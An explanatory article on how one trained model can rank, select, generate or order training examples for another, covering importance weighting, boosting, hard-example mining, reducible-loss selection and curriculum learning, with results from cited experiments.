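# Using trained models to build other AI systems: hard-case mining, curricula and AI-assisted engineering

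## What does it mean for one model to help train another?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers using examples. Training on labelled pictures, for example, produces a rule for telling pedestrians from lamp posts without anyone having to write it down. That rule depends heavily on which pictures the training used and how often.

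For most of the field's history, developers trained models on whatever examples they could gather, presented in random order. Increasingly, they use a model they have already trained to help train another. That model may rank the examples, discard some, write new ones, or do some of the related engineering work.

### Loss, gradient steps and batches

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is a number that expresses how wrong the model's output is on one example. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. This loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01.

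The training procedure then computes the gradient, which records for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the move. Each move is called a gradient step, and training a large model takes many thousands of them. Computing the loss over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the procedure averages it over a small group of examples, called a batch. Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Curriculum Learning*, a survey of nearly 200 works, that developers usually fill each batch at random.

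Three kinds of training are common in this field. In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct answer, and the loss measures how far the model's answer is from it. In imitation learning, the answers are a demonstrator's actions, such as the steering angle a human driver chose, and the model learns to act the same way in similar situations. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward instead of a correct answer, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more probable. A training case may therefore be a labelled image, a few seconds of recorded driving or a task to attempt.

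### Selector, learner and pool

The learner is the model being trained. The selector is the model that scores, filters, orders or writes the learner's training cases, and the pool is the set of cases the selector can choose from. The selector may be a separate model, an earlier version of the learner, or the learner itself, in which case its current mistakes determine what it trains on next.

A selector can do four jobs.

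- **Ranking.** The selector gives every case in the pool a score, often an estimate of how likely a model is to fail on it. Weinshall and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, used a second classifier to rank training examples by presumed difficulty, because a human teacher's scores may be unreliable or too expensive.
- **Selecting.** The selector decides which cases enter training and how often. It can admit or reject a case outright, change its chance of entering a batch, or change how much its loss counts.
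- **Generating.** The selector writes or simulates cases that were not in the pool, for example new arithmetic problems or a traffic scene that no camera recorded.
- **Engineering.** An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on their output, cleans data, edits the training code, starts a run and reads the measurements.

Developers can use the same difficulty ranking in opposite ways. Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, ran nine standard learning algorithms over 52 small datasets and scored each example by how often the algorithms misclassified it. They used the scores to introduce hard examples late, to remove the hardest ones, and to keep boosting, a method that emphasises errors, from fitting outliers. Ordering the examples raised average accuracy from 81% to 84%, and removing the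 hardest helped most. A developer who mines hard cases uses the same kind of score to train more on the hard examples. Which approach is right depends on why the examples are hard. The score alone doesn't show this, because mislabelled examples and correctly labelled examples of something rare are both hard for every algorithm.

All four jobs differ from distillation, a more familiar way for one model to help train another. In distillation, the developer picks the inputs, a teacher model produces an output for each, and the learner trains to match those outputs. A selector instead determines which cases the learner trains on, and the answers may come from people, recorded events or an automatic checker. One model can do both, as when a language model writes a question together with a worked solution. The question and the solution can go wrong separately. For example, the solution may be correct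 but the question useless for training.

### What changes when a selector changes the frequencies

Any selector that chooses among existing cases changes how often the learner sees each one. The natural frequency of a case x, P(x), is the share of all cases the model would meet in use that are of that kind. Its sampling frequency, Q(x), is its share of the training batches. Random sampling from a representative pool gives Q = P.

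Suppose one kind of case occurs once in 10,000. A random batch of 256 holds 256 × 0.0001 = 0.0256 such cases on average, or about one in every 39 batches. The other 38 batches give the model no direct training on it. A selector that recognises the case might sample it 100 times as often, which raises Q(x) to 1 in 100 and the average to 2.56 per batch.

This changes the quantity that training minimises from the average loss over the natural mix of cases to the average loss over the selector's mix. Suppose the loss is 4.6 on the rare case and 0.1 on everything else. Under random sampling, the rare case contributes 0.0001 × 4.6 = 0.00046 to an average of about 0.100, or roughly half of one per cent. At 100 times the frequency, it contributes 0.046 to an average of 0.145, or nearly a third. Training is therefore much more likely to improve performance on the rare case even when that makes performance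 on common ones slightly worse.

Importance weights undo the change. The importance weight of a case is its natural frequency divided by its sampling frequency, P(x)/Q(x), and the training procedure multiplies the case's loss by it. The average over the selector's mix then becomes

Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · L(x) = Σ P(x) · L(x)

where the sum runs over all cases. Q(x) cancels, and what remains is the plain average over the natural mix. In the example the rare case gets a weight of 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, and every other case gets 0.9999/0.99 = 1.01.

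| | Random sampling | Rare case 100 times as often, no weights | Rare case 100 times as often, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cases per batch of 256 | 0.0256 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Weight on the rare case | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average loss | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.100 |
| Rare case's share of that average | 0.5% | 32% | 0.5% |

Sampling a rare case more often and then reducing its weight to cancel the effect leaves the training objective unchanged but makes the case's contribution steadier. Random sampling delivers that contribution all at once, about every 39 batches, while weighted sampling spreads the same total in small pieces over nearly every batch. This reduces the contribution's variance from batch to batch by a factor of about 100.

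Developers often omit the weights on purpose. If the rare case is a child running into the road, its natural frequency understates its importance, and the developer wants it to count for more than half of one per cent of the average loss. Using the unweighted mix is then a judgement about importance, which somebody ought to make deliberately. The choice hardly matters if a single setting of the parameters gives the lowest possible loss on every case, because that setting also minimises every weighted average. The mix matters when lowering the loss on one case raises it on another, or when training stops before the learner does well on all of them.

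The correction can fail when the selector samples a case too rarely. Suppose the selector wrongly scores the rare case as uninteresting and samples it 100 times less often than it occurs. The case now turns up about once in 3,900 batches, with a weight of 100. Over an endless run, the weighted average would still be correct, but in a run of 3,000 batches there is a 46% chance that the case never appears, whereas random sampling would have included it about 77 times. If the selector rejects the case outright, Q(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, and no calculation on the remaining cases can recover the missing one.

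The formula also assumes that P is known. In practice, a developer has a pool, which is itself a sample collected in particular places at particular times. Weights can bring the training mix back to the pool's frequencies, but they cannot correct for differences between the pool and the world. A generated case may also have no natural frequency.

### Early history

The idea that one model's errors should shape the next model's data comes from learning theory. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, asked whether an algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing could become as accurate as one likes, and proved that it could. His construction, the first form of boosting, trains three models on three different distributions:

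1. The first model trains on the original distribution.
2. The second trains on a filtered stream in which the first model is right on half the cases and wrong on the other half.
3. The third trains only on cases where the first two disagree.

The three models then vote. If each has an error rate of at most a on its own distribution, the vote's error rate is at most 3a² − 2a³. For example, an error rate of 30% falls to at most 21.6%. Repeating the construction lowers the rate further.

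AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, made the method practical. It keeps a weight on every training example, and after each round it raises the weights of the examples that the latest model got wrong and lowers the rest. If that model's weighted error is 20%, AdaBoost doubles the weights of the examples it got wrong and halves the others, then rescales them all so that each group has half the total weight. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) explains that an algorithm that cannot use weights can instead train on examples resampled in proportion to them. It also reports a problem that still affects hard-case mining. The examples with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabelled or inherently ambiguous, and when there are very many of these, emphasizing them harms accuracy.

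Computer vision researchers developed a similar practice for a different reason. A face detector needs training examples of things that are not faces, and almost every patch of every photograph is one, so researchers must choose which to include. In *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) used the detector's errors to select them. They trained the detector on a small set, ran it on other images, added the patches it wrongly classified as faces to the training data as non-faces, and trained it again. Their final database held 4,150 face patterns and 43,166 non-face patterns.

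Rowley, Baluja and Kanade adopted the procedure for a neural network soon afterwards, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*. They started with 1,000 images of random pixels as non-faces. In each round, they ran the network on photographs of scenery and added up to 250 of its false alarms, chosen at random, to the non-faces. A typical run selected about 8,000 non-faces from 146,212,178 available patches, or roughly one in 18,000. On a test set with 155 faces, a combination of two such networks found 92.9% of them and produced 64 false alarms.

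This is the basic form of hard-case mining, which finds the cases a model fails on and trains on them more often. The model selects its own training examples, but it can find only the kinds of error that its pool of images allows. The scenery contained no faces, so the search could turn up false alarms but not faces that the network had overlooked. The faces it missed in testing included babies with fingers in their mouths, which Rowley and his co-authors attributed to the scarcity of such pictures in the training data. Sung and Poggio had pointed out that the same technique could also enlarge the set of faces, but that requires pictures in which someone has already marked the faces.

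Boosting and false-alarm mining both move training towards the difficult cases. The opposite proposal, to start with the easy ones, goes back at least to the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who argued in 1993 from experiments with a simple artificial grammar that a network may need to start small. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave the idea its name and a formal definition. Each case x has a weight W(x) between 0 and 1, and the sampling frequency is proportional to the weight times the natural frequency:

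Q(x) ∝ W(x) · P(x)

Early in training, the weights W(x) favour easy cases. The weights may only rise as training proceeds, and the mix must grow more varied (its entropy, a measure of spread, must increase). At the end every weight is 1, so the training mix Q equals the natural mix P. A curriculum in this strict sense therefore distorts the natural mix only temporarily. At any point in training, the importance weight P(x)/Q(x) is 1/W(x) times a constant.

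One of the paper's experiments shows how large the temporary distortion can be. The researchers trained a small language model on five-word windows of Wikipedia text, and on the first pass skipped every window that contained a word outside the 5,000 most frequent. That left 270 million of 631 million windows, so more than half were never sampled on that pass. Later passes added 5,000 words at a time to the allowed vocabulary, up to 20,000, and the final model performed slightly better than one trained on the full vocabulary throughout.

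People designed these curricula by hand, using word frequency or, in an experiment with geometric figures, showing squares before other rectangles. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a learner might instead choose examples that were neither too easy nor too hard for it, which would at least let it set the pace of its training.

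## How can a model tell which examples are worth training on?

The ideal score for a training example would be the amount by which training on it lowers the learner's loss on new data. A developer could measure this directly by taking a gradient step on the example, recomputing the loss on held-out data (examples kept back from training) and undoing the step. With 320 candidates and 10,000 held-out examples, choosing one batch this way would take 3.2 million loss computations. Developers instead use estimates that need less computation, each of which is inaccurate for particular kinds of example.

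Forward passes are a convenient unit for comparing amounts of compute. In a forward pass, the model processes an example and produces an output, which is used to calculate the loss. Training on the example also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient, and the two passes together take about three times as much compute as the forward pass alone.

### Current loss

The simplest score is the learner's current loss on the example, which takes one forward pass to compute. An example the learner already handles well has near-zero loss and usually a tiny gradient, so training on it again barely changes the learner. In reinforcement learning, the pass rate is used similarly. Waymo, a self-driving company, trained a separate model to predict how difficult a driving scene would be.

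Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) applied the loss score to object detectors in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*. A detector sorts thousands of regions in each photograph into object types or background, and background regions may outnumber objects by 70 to 1. Earlier developers had mined false alarms in rounds, as Sung and Poggio did for faces, and kept the detector fixed during each search. Those pauses would have slowed the training of a deep network, which takes hundreds of thousands of gradient steps. Online hard example mining searches within each gradient step instead. Each step loads two photographs with about 4,000 candidate regions between them and computes the loss on every region. It discards regions that largely overlap a higher-loss one, then trains on the 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each photograph.

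On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 types of object, this raised the detector's average precision from 67.2% to 69.9%. Training on all the regions reached only 68.7%, even after the researchers retuned the step size. The method lengthened each training step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds on the larger of their two networks. Precision rose from 37.8% to 46.5% on bottles but fell from 74.6% to 71.2% on aeroplanes.

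People had marked the objects in those photographs by hand, so a high loss usually meant a difficult region. Labels collected automatically from the web are much less reliable, and a wrong label produces a high loss when the learner's answer is right. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With clean labels, training on the highest-loss examples reached a final accuracy of 90%, against 87% for random sampling. After the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels, random sampling reached 85%, but high-loss selection reached only 28% and picked corrupted examples far more often than chance.

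### Gradient size

The length of an example's gradient measures how far training on it would move the parameters. Computing it exactly requires a backward pass for every candidate, so researchers often estimate it from the network's last layer. For a standard classifier, the gradient with respect to the correct class's output score is p − 1, where p here is the probability the learner assigns to the correct class. Its size is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. Gradient size therefore tracks the loss closely and is just as vulnerable to wrong labels. In the test with corrupted labels, selecting examples by gradient size led to a final accuracy of 23%.

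A variant samples examples with large gradients more often and then applies importance weights. It reached 84% on the same corrupted data, close to random sampling. The weights cancel the oversampling, so neither mislabelled nor useful examples count more than they would under random sampling.

### Uncertainty and active learning

Loss and gradient size both require the correct answer. Uncertainty does not, because it depends only on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A common measure is the entropy

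H(x) = −Σ p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the probability of answer k. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. It costs one forward pass. This makes it useful for active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people will label.

An ambiguous example, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, may stay uncertain however long the model trains, so a selector that picks uncertain examples keeps choosing it. The selector also misses confident mistakes, which may be the errors a developer most wants to find. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong one of two answers, the entropy is 0.056, the same as if that answer were right. The loss would be 4.6, but computing it requires a label.

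Google uses a more elaborate form of active learning to find advertisements that break its policies. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a cycle in which a language model first labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or benign. The system groups similar ads under each label and finds where groups with different labels overlap. From these overlaps it picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels, and human experts judge them. The system uses some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model (train it further) and the rest to evaluate it. The cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts stops rising.

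Krause and Chang trained the same models on either about 100,000 crowdsourced labels or 250 to 450 expert labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the expert labels, the kappa of a model with 3.25 billion parameters rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters hardly changed.

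This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The expert labels were better, since the crowdsourced labels agreed with them at only 0.59 and 0.41 on the two tasks. About 40% of the selected ads broke the policy, compared with about 5% of the crowdsourced set. The test ads also came from the selection procedure, so they over-represent borderline cases. And if a new kind of clickbait resembled only benign ads and the first model labelled it benign, nothing in the procedure would send it to an expert.

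### Similarity to a target gradient

The direction of a gradient matters as well as its length. Suppose a developer has a target set, a small collection of examples on which the learner should do well. Let g be the gradient of a candidate's loss and g_target the gradient of the average loss on the target set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, give the effect of one gradient step in this form:

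change in target loss ≈ −η (g_target · g) + (η²/2) gᵀCg

C is a matrix that describes how the target loss curves. When the step size η is small, the first term dominates, and the dot product g_target · g can serve as the score. The score is positive when a step on the candidate would lower the target loss. Researchers call estimates of this kind influence scores.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the target gradient is (1, 0). A candidate with gradient (0.5, 0.1) scores 0.5, and one with gradient (−3, 2) scores −3. Ranking by gradient size would choose the second candidate, whose gradient is seven times as long, even though training on it would increase the target loss.

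Protecting against harmful examples this way takes a lot of computation. Each candidate needs its own gradient, which has as many entries as the model has parameters, so practical versions compress it. The target gradient also changes during training and needs regular updating. The approximation fails when steps are large enough for the curvature term to matter. Even an exact score would reflect only the target set, so a kind of case missing from that set can score well only if training on it also helps with cases the set contains.

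Recent work on language models relies on such target sets. *OPUS* (2026) selects pre-training data at every iteration, guided by a validation set that is never used for training. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) scores each example by how much it helps reduce the loss on a smaller, higher-quality held-out set. To limit computation, the method uses in-context learning, in which a model draws on examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. The scores can be used to select examples or to change how much each one counts in training. Whoever builds the held-out set decides what counts as a useful example by choosing its contents, which might be a hand-picked sample from the target domain or training examples that a stronger model has corrected.

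### Reducible loss

Scoring examples by reducible loss is also meant to lower the loss on held-out data, but it needs no gradients. Let D be the data the learner has already trained on, H the held-out examples, and (x, y) a candidate input with its label. The best candidate is the one that makes the held-out labels most probable once the learner has trained on it. Mindermann and colleagues derived their score, RHO-LOSS, as follows.

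1. By Bayes' rule, the joint probability of the candidate's label and the held-out labels factors in two ways:

   p(y | x, D) · p(H | D, (x, y)) = p(H | D) · p(y | x, D, H)

2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   log p(H | D, (x, y)) = log p(H | D) + log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

3. The term log p(H | D) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, and what remains is

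   L(y | x; D) − L(y | x; D, H)

The result is that a candidate helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the candidate. The selector can therefore measure the second quantity without training on any candidate. This holds for an ideal Bayesian learner, which no neural network is, so the method makes three approximations. It uses ordinary gradient descent, it replaces the second model with a reference model trained once on H alone, and it makes that reference model small. The working formula is

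reducible loss = learner's loss − reference model's loss

In a test on handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those from a method that requires much more computing power. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was about 0.75 after the first approximation, 0.63 after the second and 0.51 after all three.

Four invented examples show how the rule behaves.

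| Example | Learner's loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant outlier | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Learnable | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Ranking by the learner's loss puts the mislabelled example first and the outlier second. Ranking by reference loss alone, lowest first, picks the example that the learner already knows. Ranking by reducible loss picks the learnable example. The reference model gives that example's correct answer a probability of 0.67 and the learner gives it only 0.14, so the answer is predictable but the learner hasn't learned it yet.

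In most of the experiments, the selector scored 320 random examples at each step and the learner trained on the 32 with the highest reducible loss. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Epochs, random sampling | Epochs, reducible loss | Final accuracy, random / reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M (web images) | 69% | 30 | 2 | 70% / 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 79 | 39 | 87% / 91% |
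| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 75% | 62 | 27 | 85% / 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.5% | 133 | 77 | 54% / 61% |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 75% | 34 | 3 | 76% / 80% |

The largest saving came on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs with many wrong labels, where the method needed 18 times fewer steps on average across several network designs. The reference model had trained on a tenth of the data and reached only 62% accuracy.

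### Rare cases that resemble noise

A high reference loss can mean that a label is wrong or that the reference model's data contained nothing similar. Suppose a correctly labelled image shows a pedestrian in a full-body animal costume. If the reference data included no such person, the reference model's loss might be 3.9 and the learner's 4.0. The mislabelled example has the same losses, so the formula gives both examples a score of 0.1.

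The score can fall further as the learner improves. If the learner happens to train on a few costumed pedestrians and its loss on them drops to 2.0, the reducible loss becomes 2.0 − 3.9 = −1.9. The case now ranks below the example the learner already knows, so the selector drops it even though the learner still gives the right answer a probability of only 0.14.

This is an inference from the formula. Mindermann and colleagues' closest test used classes that were rare in the reference data rather than absent. They kept every image from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of the images from the other 80. Compared with random sampling, selection by loss or gradient size picked the rare classes more often, while selection by reducible loss picked them somewhat less often. The reference model had a higher loss on the rare classes because its data contained fewer examples of them.

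The method aims to reduce the average held-out loss, which a very rare case can barely change, so this is correct by its own objective. Whether such a case is an irrelevant outlier or a dangerous gap depends on how much harm a mistake on it would do, which neither loss measures. Mindermann and colleagues raise a related concern about minority groups and suggest training the reference model on unbiased data, but this would help only with groups that somebody knew to include.

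### Small selectors for large learners

Scoring ten candidates for each one used takes 10 forward passes, on top of the equivalent of 3 for training. Each step therefore requires about 4.3 times as much computation as usual, so the method must save more than three-quarters of the steps to reduce the total. On Clothing-1M, it used 2.7 times less computation than random sampling, even counting the reference model's training.

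An independent test on language models found no such gain. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a text model, for fixed times on one graphics processor. After 24 hours, reducible-loss selection scored 77.8 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, against 78.3 for random sampling. The time spent selecting examples was only part of the explanation, because the method still scored 77.2 against 77.8 in a 12-hour run that didn't count this time. The researchers also shrank the step size to its minimum just as each time budget ran out. Models perform best at that point, so measuring a baseline earlier can make another method look faster than it is.

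A cheaper selector deals with the cost. Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023), in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, express the condition for a net saving as

(3F_learner + ρF_score)β + 3F_reference < 3F_learner

F_learner and F_reference are the compute needed for one forward pass through each model, and F_score is the compute needed to score one candidate. ρ is the number of candidates scored per example used, and β is the fraction of the usual training steps that the learner still needs. In the original method, F_score includes a pass through the large learner. Evans and colleagues replaced that pass with one through a second small model, trained alongside the learner on the same selected batches.

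If the scoring models use 47 times less compute than the learner, two candidates are scored per training example, and training takes 26% fewer steps, the compute comes to about 2.35 F_learner, compared with 3 F_learner without selection. That saves roughly 22%. Smaller selectors saved fewer steps, but the decline was slow, from 31% with a selector that used a quarter of the learner's compute to 16% with one about 1,000 times smaller than the learner. Selecting by low reference loss alone worked with the largest selector but did much worse with the smaller ones.

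A likely reason is that both losses in the difference now come from models of the same size. An example too hard for a small model has a high loss in both, so the difference is near zero. If so, the method would also miss examples that only the large learner could master. Mixing the sizes can also fail. In a test on Google's JFT image collection, combining the large learner's loss with a tiny reference model's saved no steps and used about 79% more computation. But on CIFAR-10 and similar small datasets, Mindermann and colleagues found that a reference network with 21 times fewer parameters worked as well as a full-sized one.

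The reference model can be trained at the same time as the learner. Evans and colleagues tried this and saved 17% of the steps, compared with 18% when they trained the reference model beforehand. They trained it on all the random candidates, including those that the selector then rejected. This probably matters, because when Mindermann and colleagues kept updating a reference model on only the selected examples, its accuracy declined and the learner's final accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.1%.

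JEST, a later Google DeepMind method for training models to match pictures with captions, scores whole batches because the difficulty of each pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) built each batch in 16 parts, scoring the remaining candidates against those already chosen. The method matched a leading model with up to 13 times fewer training iterations, and a version that scored low-resolution images used about 10 times less computation. Part of the gain came from data filtering, because the reference model had trained on a strongly filtered set and gave higher scores to examples resembling it.

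A small language-model experiment shows that ranking all training text together can hurt performance on some sources. Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, scored text by how much an 82-million-parameter model improved on it between an early and a late stage of training. They used the scores to train a 124-million-parameter model. When they ranked text separately within each of seven sources, the larger model improved on all seven. When they ranked all the text together, most text from the code site GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange fell into the lowest quarter. The larger model then did worse on both, and on scientific papers from arXiv, than it did with random sampling.

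Developers also use small models to rank whole datasets, and the rankings can depend on the step size. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one web dataset, and a slight increase in the step size reversed which version came out ahead. They attribute this to the curvature term, which can outweigh the dot product once steps are no longer tiny. When they ranked 23 datasets using a step size far below the usual one, the rank correlation with the results of a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model rose above 0.95. This is good evidence that small models can rank datasets at this scale, but it doesn't show whether rankings of individual examples transfer as well.

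## Does it help to train from easy to hard?

After ranking the examples, we still have to decide when the learner should train on each one. The oldest proposal is to start with the easy ones, as Bengio and colleagues did with common words and simple shapes. Later experiments have given conflicting results, partly because changing the order usually changes something else too, such as how often each example appears or how large a step the learner takes on it.

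### Scoring and pacing functions

A curriculum has two parts. The scoring function s(x) gives each example a number, usually a measure of difficulty such as a trained model's loss on that example. The pacing function g(t) sets how many examples are available at step t. The training procedure sorts all N examples from easiest to hardest and fills each batch at random from the first g(t) of them.

A simple pacing rule is linear:

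g(t) = N · min(1, b + (1 − b) · t / (aT))

Here T is the total number of steps, b is the share of examples available at the start, and a is the fraction of the run after which all examples are available. With 50,000 images, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, training starts on the easiest 10,000 images, adds 500 more with each 1% of the run, and uses the full set for the last fifth.

This rule also changes how often each image appears. Over the whole run, the learner trains on each of the easiest 10,000 images about 1.8 times as often as under random sampling, and on the very hardest images only 0.2 times as often. The mix returns to the natural one by the end, as Bengio and colleagues' definition requires, but the hard images are never sampled more often to make up for their late start.

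Developers of large language models often train a model on most of their text only once. Sorting that text from easy to hard changes the order in which the model sees the passages, but not how often it sees each one.

### Self-paced learning

A score computed before training can go out of date, because an example that is hard for a new learner may be easy for the same learner later. In self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010, the learner's own current loss sets the order. In its simplest form, the method minimises

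Σ v_i · L_i(θ) − λ · Σ v_i

where L_i is the loss on example i, and v_i is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. With the parameters θ held fixed, including example i changes the total by L_i − λ. The best choice is therefore to include exactly those examples whose loss is below the threshold λ. The procedure trains on them, recomputes all the losses, raises λ and repeats.

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.1, 0.8 and 3.0, and λ is 1. Training starts with the first two. If this lowers the third example's loss to 1.8, raising λ to 2 adds it to the training set.

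Online hard example mining also ranks examples by loss, but it keeps those with the highest loss. Self-paced learning keeps those with a loss below λ, which excludes most mislabelled examples but also correctly labelled ones that the learner gets confidently wrong. If λ never rises above 2, an example with a loss of 4.6 can enter only if training on other examples brings its loss below 2.

### A test with 25,000 image classifiers

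Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran the largest historical test of fixed curricula in *When Do Curricula Work?*, training more than 25,000 models. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably networks that had not trained on it classified it correctly. They combined 180 pacing functions, which set how quickly the training set grows, with three orders (easy first, hard first and random). Because the training set also grew in the random order, they could separate the effect of its size from the effect of difficulty.

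In standard 100-epoch runs on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, no order gave a statistically significant benefit. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 settings will usually look good by luck alone. To allow for this, the researchers made 540 ordinary runs and averaged them in groups of three. When they used the best of the 180 group averages as the baseline, the apparent advantage disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the curriculum with the best average used a random order.

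Easy-first training did help in very short runs. The benefit appeared at 1,760 steps and was larger at 352 steps, which is about one epoch. In the 352-step runs, gradually adding examples to the training set in random order also beat ordinary training, so ordering by difficulty explains only part of the gain.

Easy-first training also helped when the labels were unreliable. When the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, it did best by a large margin at every noise level. But at 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions left the corrupted images out of training entirely. This is filtering, which is consistent with Smith and Martinez's finding that removing the hardest examples helped more than reordering them.

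The same pattern held on a larger set of food photographs. Wu and colleagues kept the classes balanced as the training set grew, so difficulty mostly determined the order within each class. This limits what the experiments can show about neglected cases, because without balancing, a curriculum could leave a difficult class out of early training almost entirely.

### Ordering text for language models

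Language-model training resembles the conditions in which curricula helped, because the text is noisy and the learner sees most of it only once. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested curricula in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared a random order with three sorted orders of the same passages.

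One order was based on the variety of verbs in each passage, measured as the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number. Another was based on average word frequency, with rare words first. This is the reverse of Bengio and colleagues' curriculum, but loss still roughly increases through the order, because many passages full of rare words are computer code or structured data, which are easy to predict. The third was based on the age at which people typically learn each word, and had no consistent effect on the grammar tests.

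In those tests, the model picks which of two similar sentences is grammatical, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives accuracy for the two largest effects. One test covers questions about an object, where "what Mary bought" is correct and "what Mary bought the book" is not. The other covers phrases such as "at least" and "at most".

| Parameters | Object questions, random order | Object questions, sorted by verb variety | "At least" phrases, random order | "At least" phrases, sorted by word frequency |
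|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

On average, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on object questions by about 9 points, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on the other test by about 14. Both effects reversed at 410 million parameters. The researchers chose these tests because they showed large differences, and repeated runs with new random seeds only at the two smallest sizes. The averages therefore probably overstate the effects a developer would see on a test chosen in advance.

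The orders changed more than linguistic difficulty. Sorting by word frequency moved text from GitHub towards the start and general web text towards the end. The extremes of the rankings also contained junk, such as long runs of one letter at the high-frequency end and lists of verbs with translations at the high-variety end. A learner trained in these orders may be responding to the changing mix of sources. Separating that effect from the effect of difficulty would require sorting within each source, as Fan and Jaggi did.

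Sorting did seem to make small models more stable late in training. With random order, the smaller models' loss improved at first, then worsened as the run approached 300 billion tokens. Their output layers also deteriorated, a problem the sorted runs largely avoided. In a check at 31 million parameters, reversing the verb-variety order removed its late advantage in accuracy. These conditions are extreme, however, since 300 billion tokens is over 21,000 tokens per parameter for a 14-million-parameter model. The difference in stability had largely disappeared by 410 million parameters, and an additional comparison at one billion parameters also found only small differences.

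### Ordering problems in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model on questions with worked answers. Its datasets are much smaller than those used in pre-training, so they are easy to sort. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 mathematics problems, sorted by each of ten measures of difficulty, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. They tested every fine-tuned model on five sets of problems.

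No training order was consistently best. For example, results were mixed when difficulty was measured by the number of reasoning steps a problem needs. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model and test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
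| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma3-4B, MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

On GSM8K, all three models did best when training started with the longest problems, and Llama's gain of 8.4 points is hard to dismiss. On MATH, two models did best with easy problems first and the third did best with shuffled problems. The paper concludes that curricula based on problem difficulty consistently beat shuffling, but all eight such curricula lowered Mistral's MATH score.

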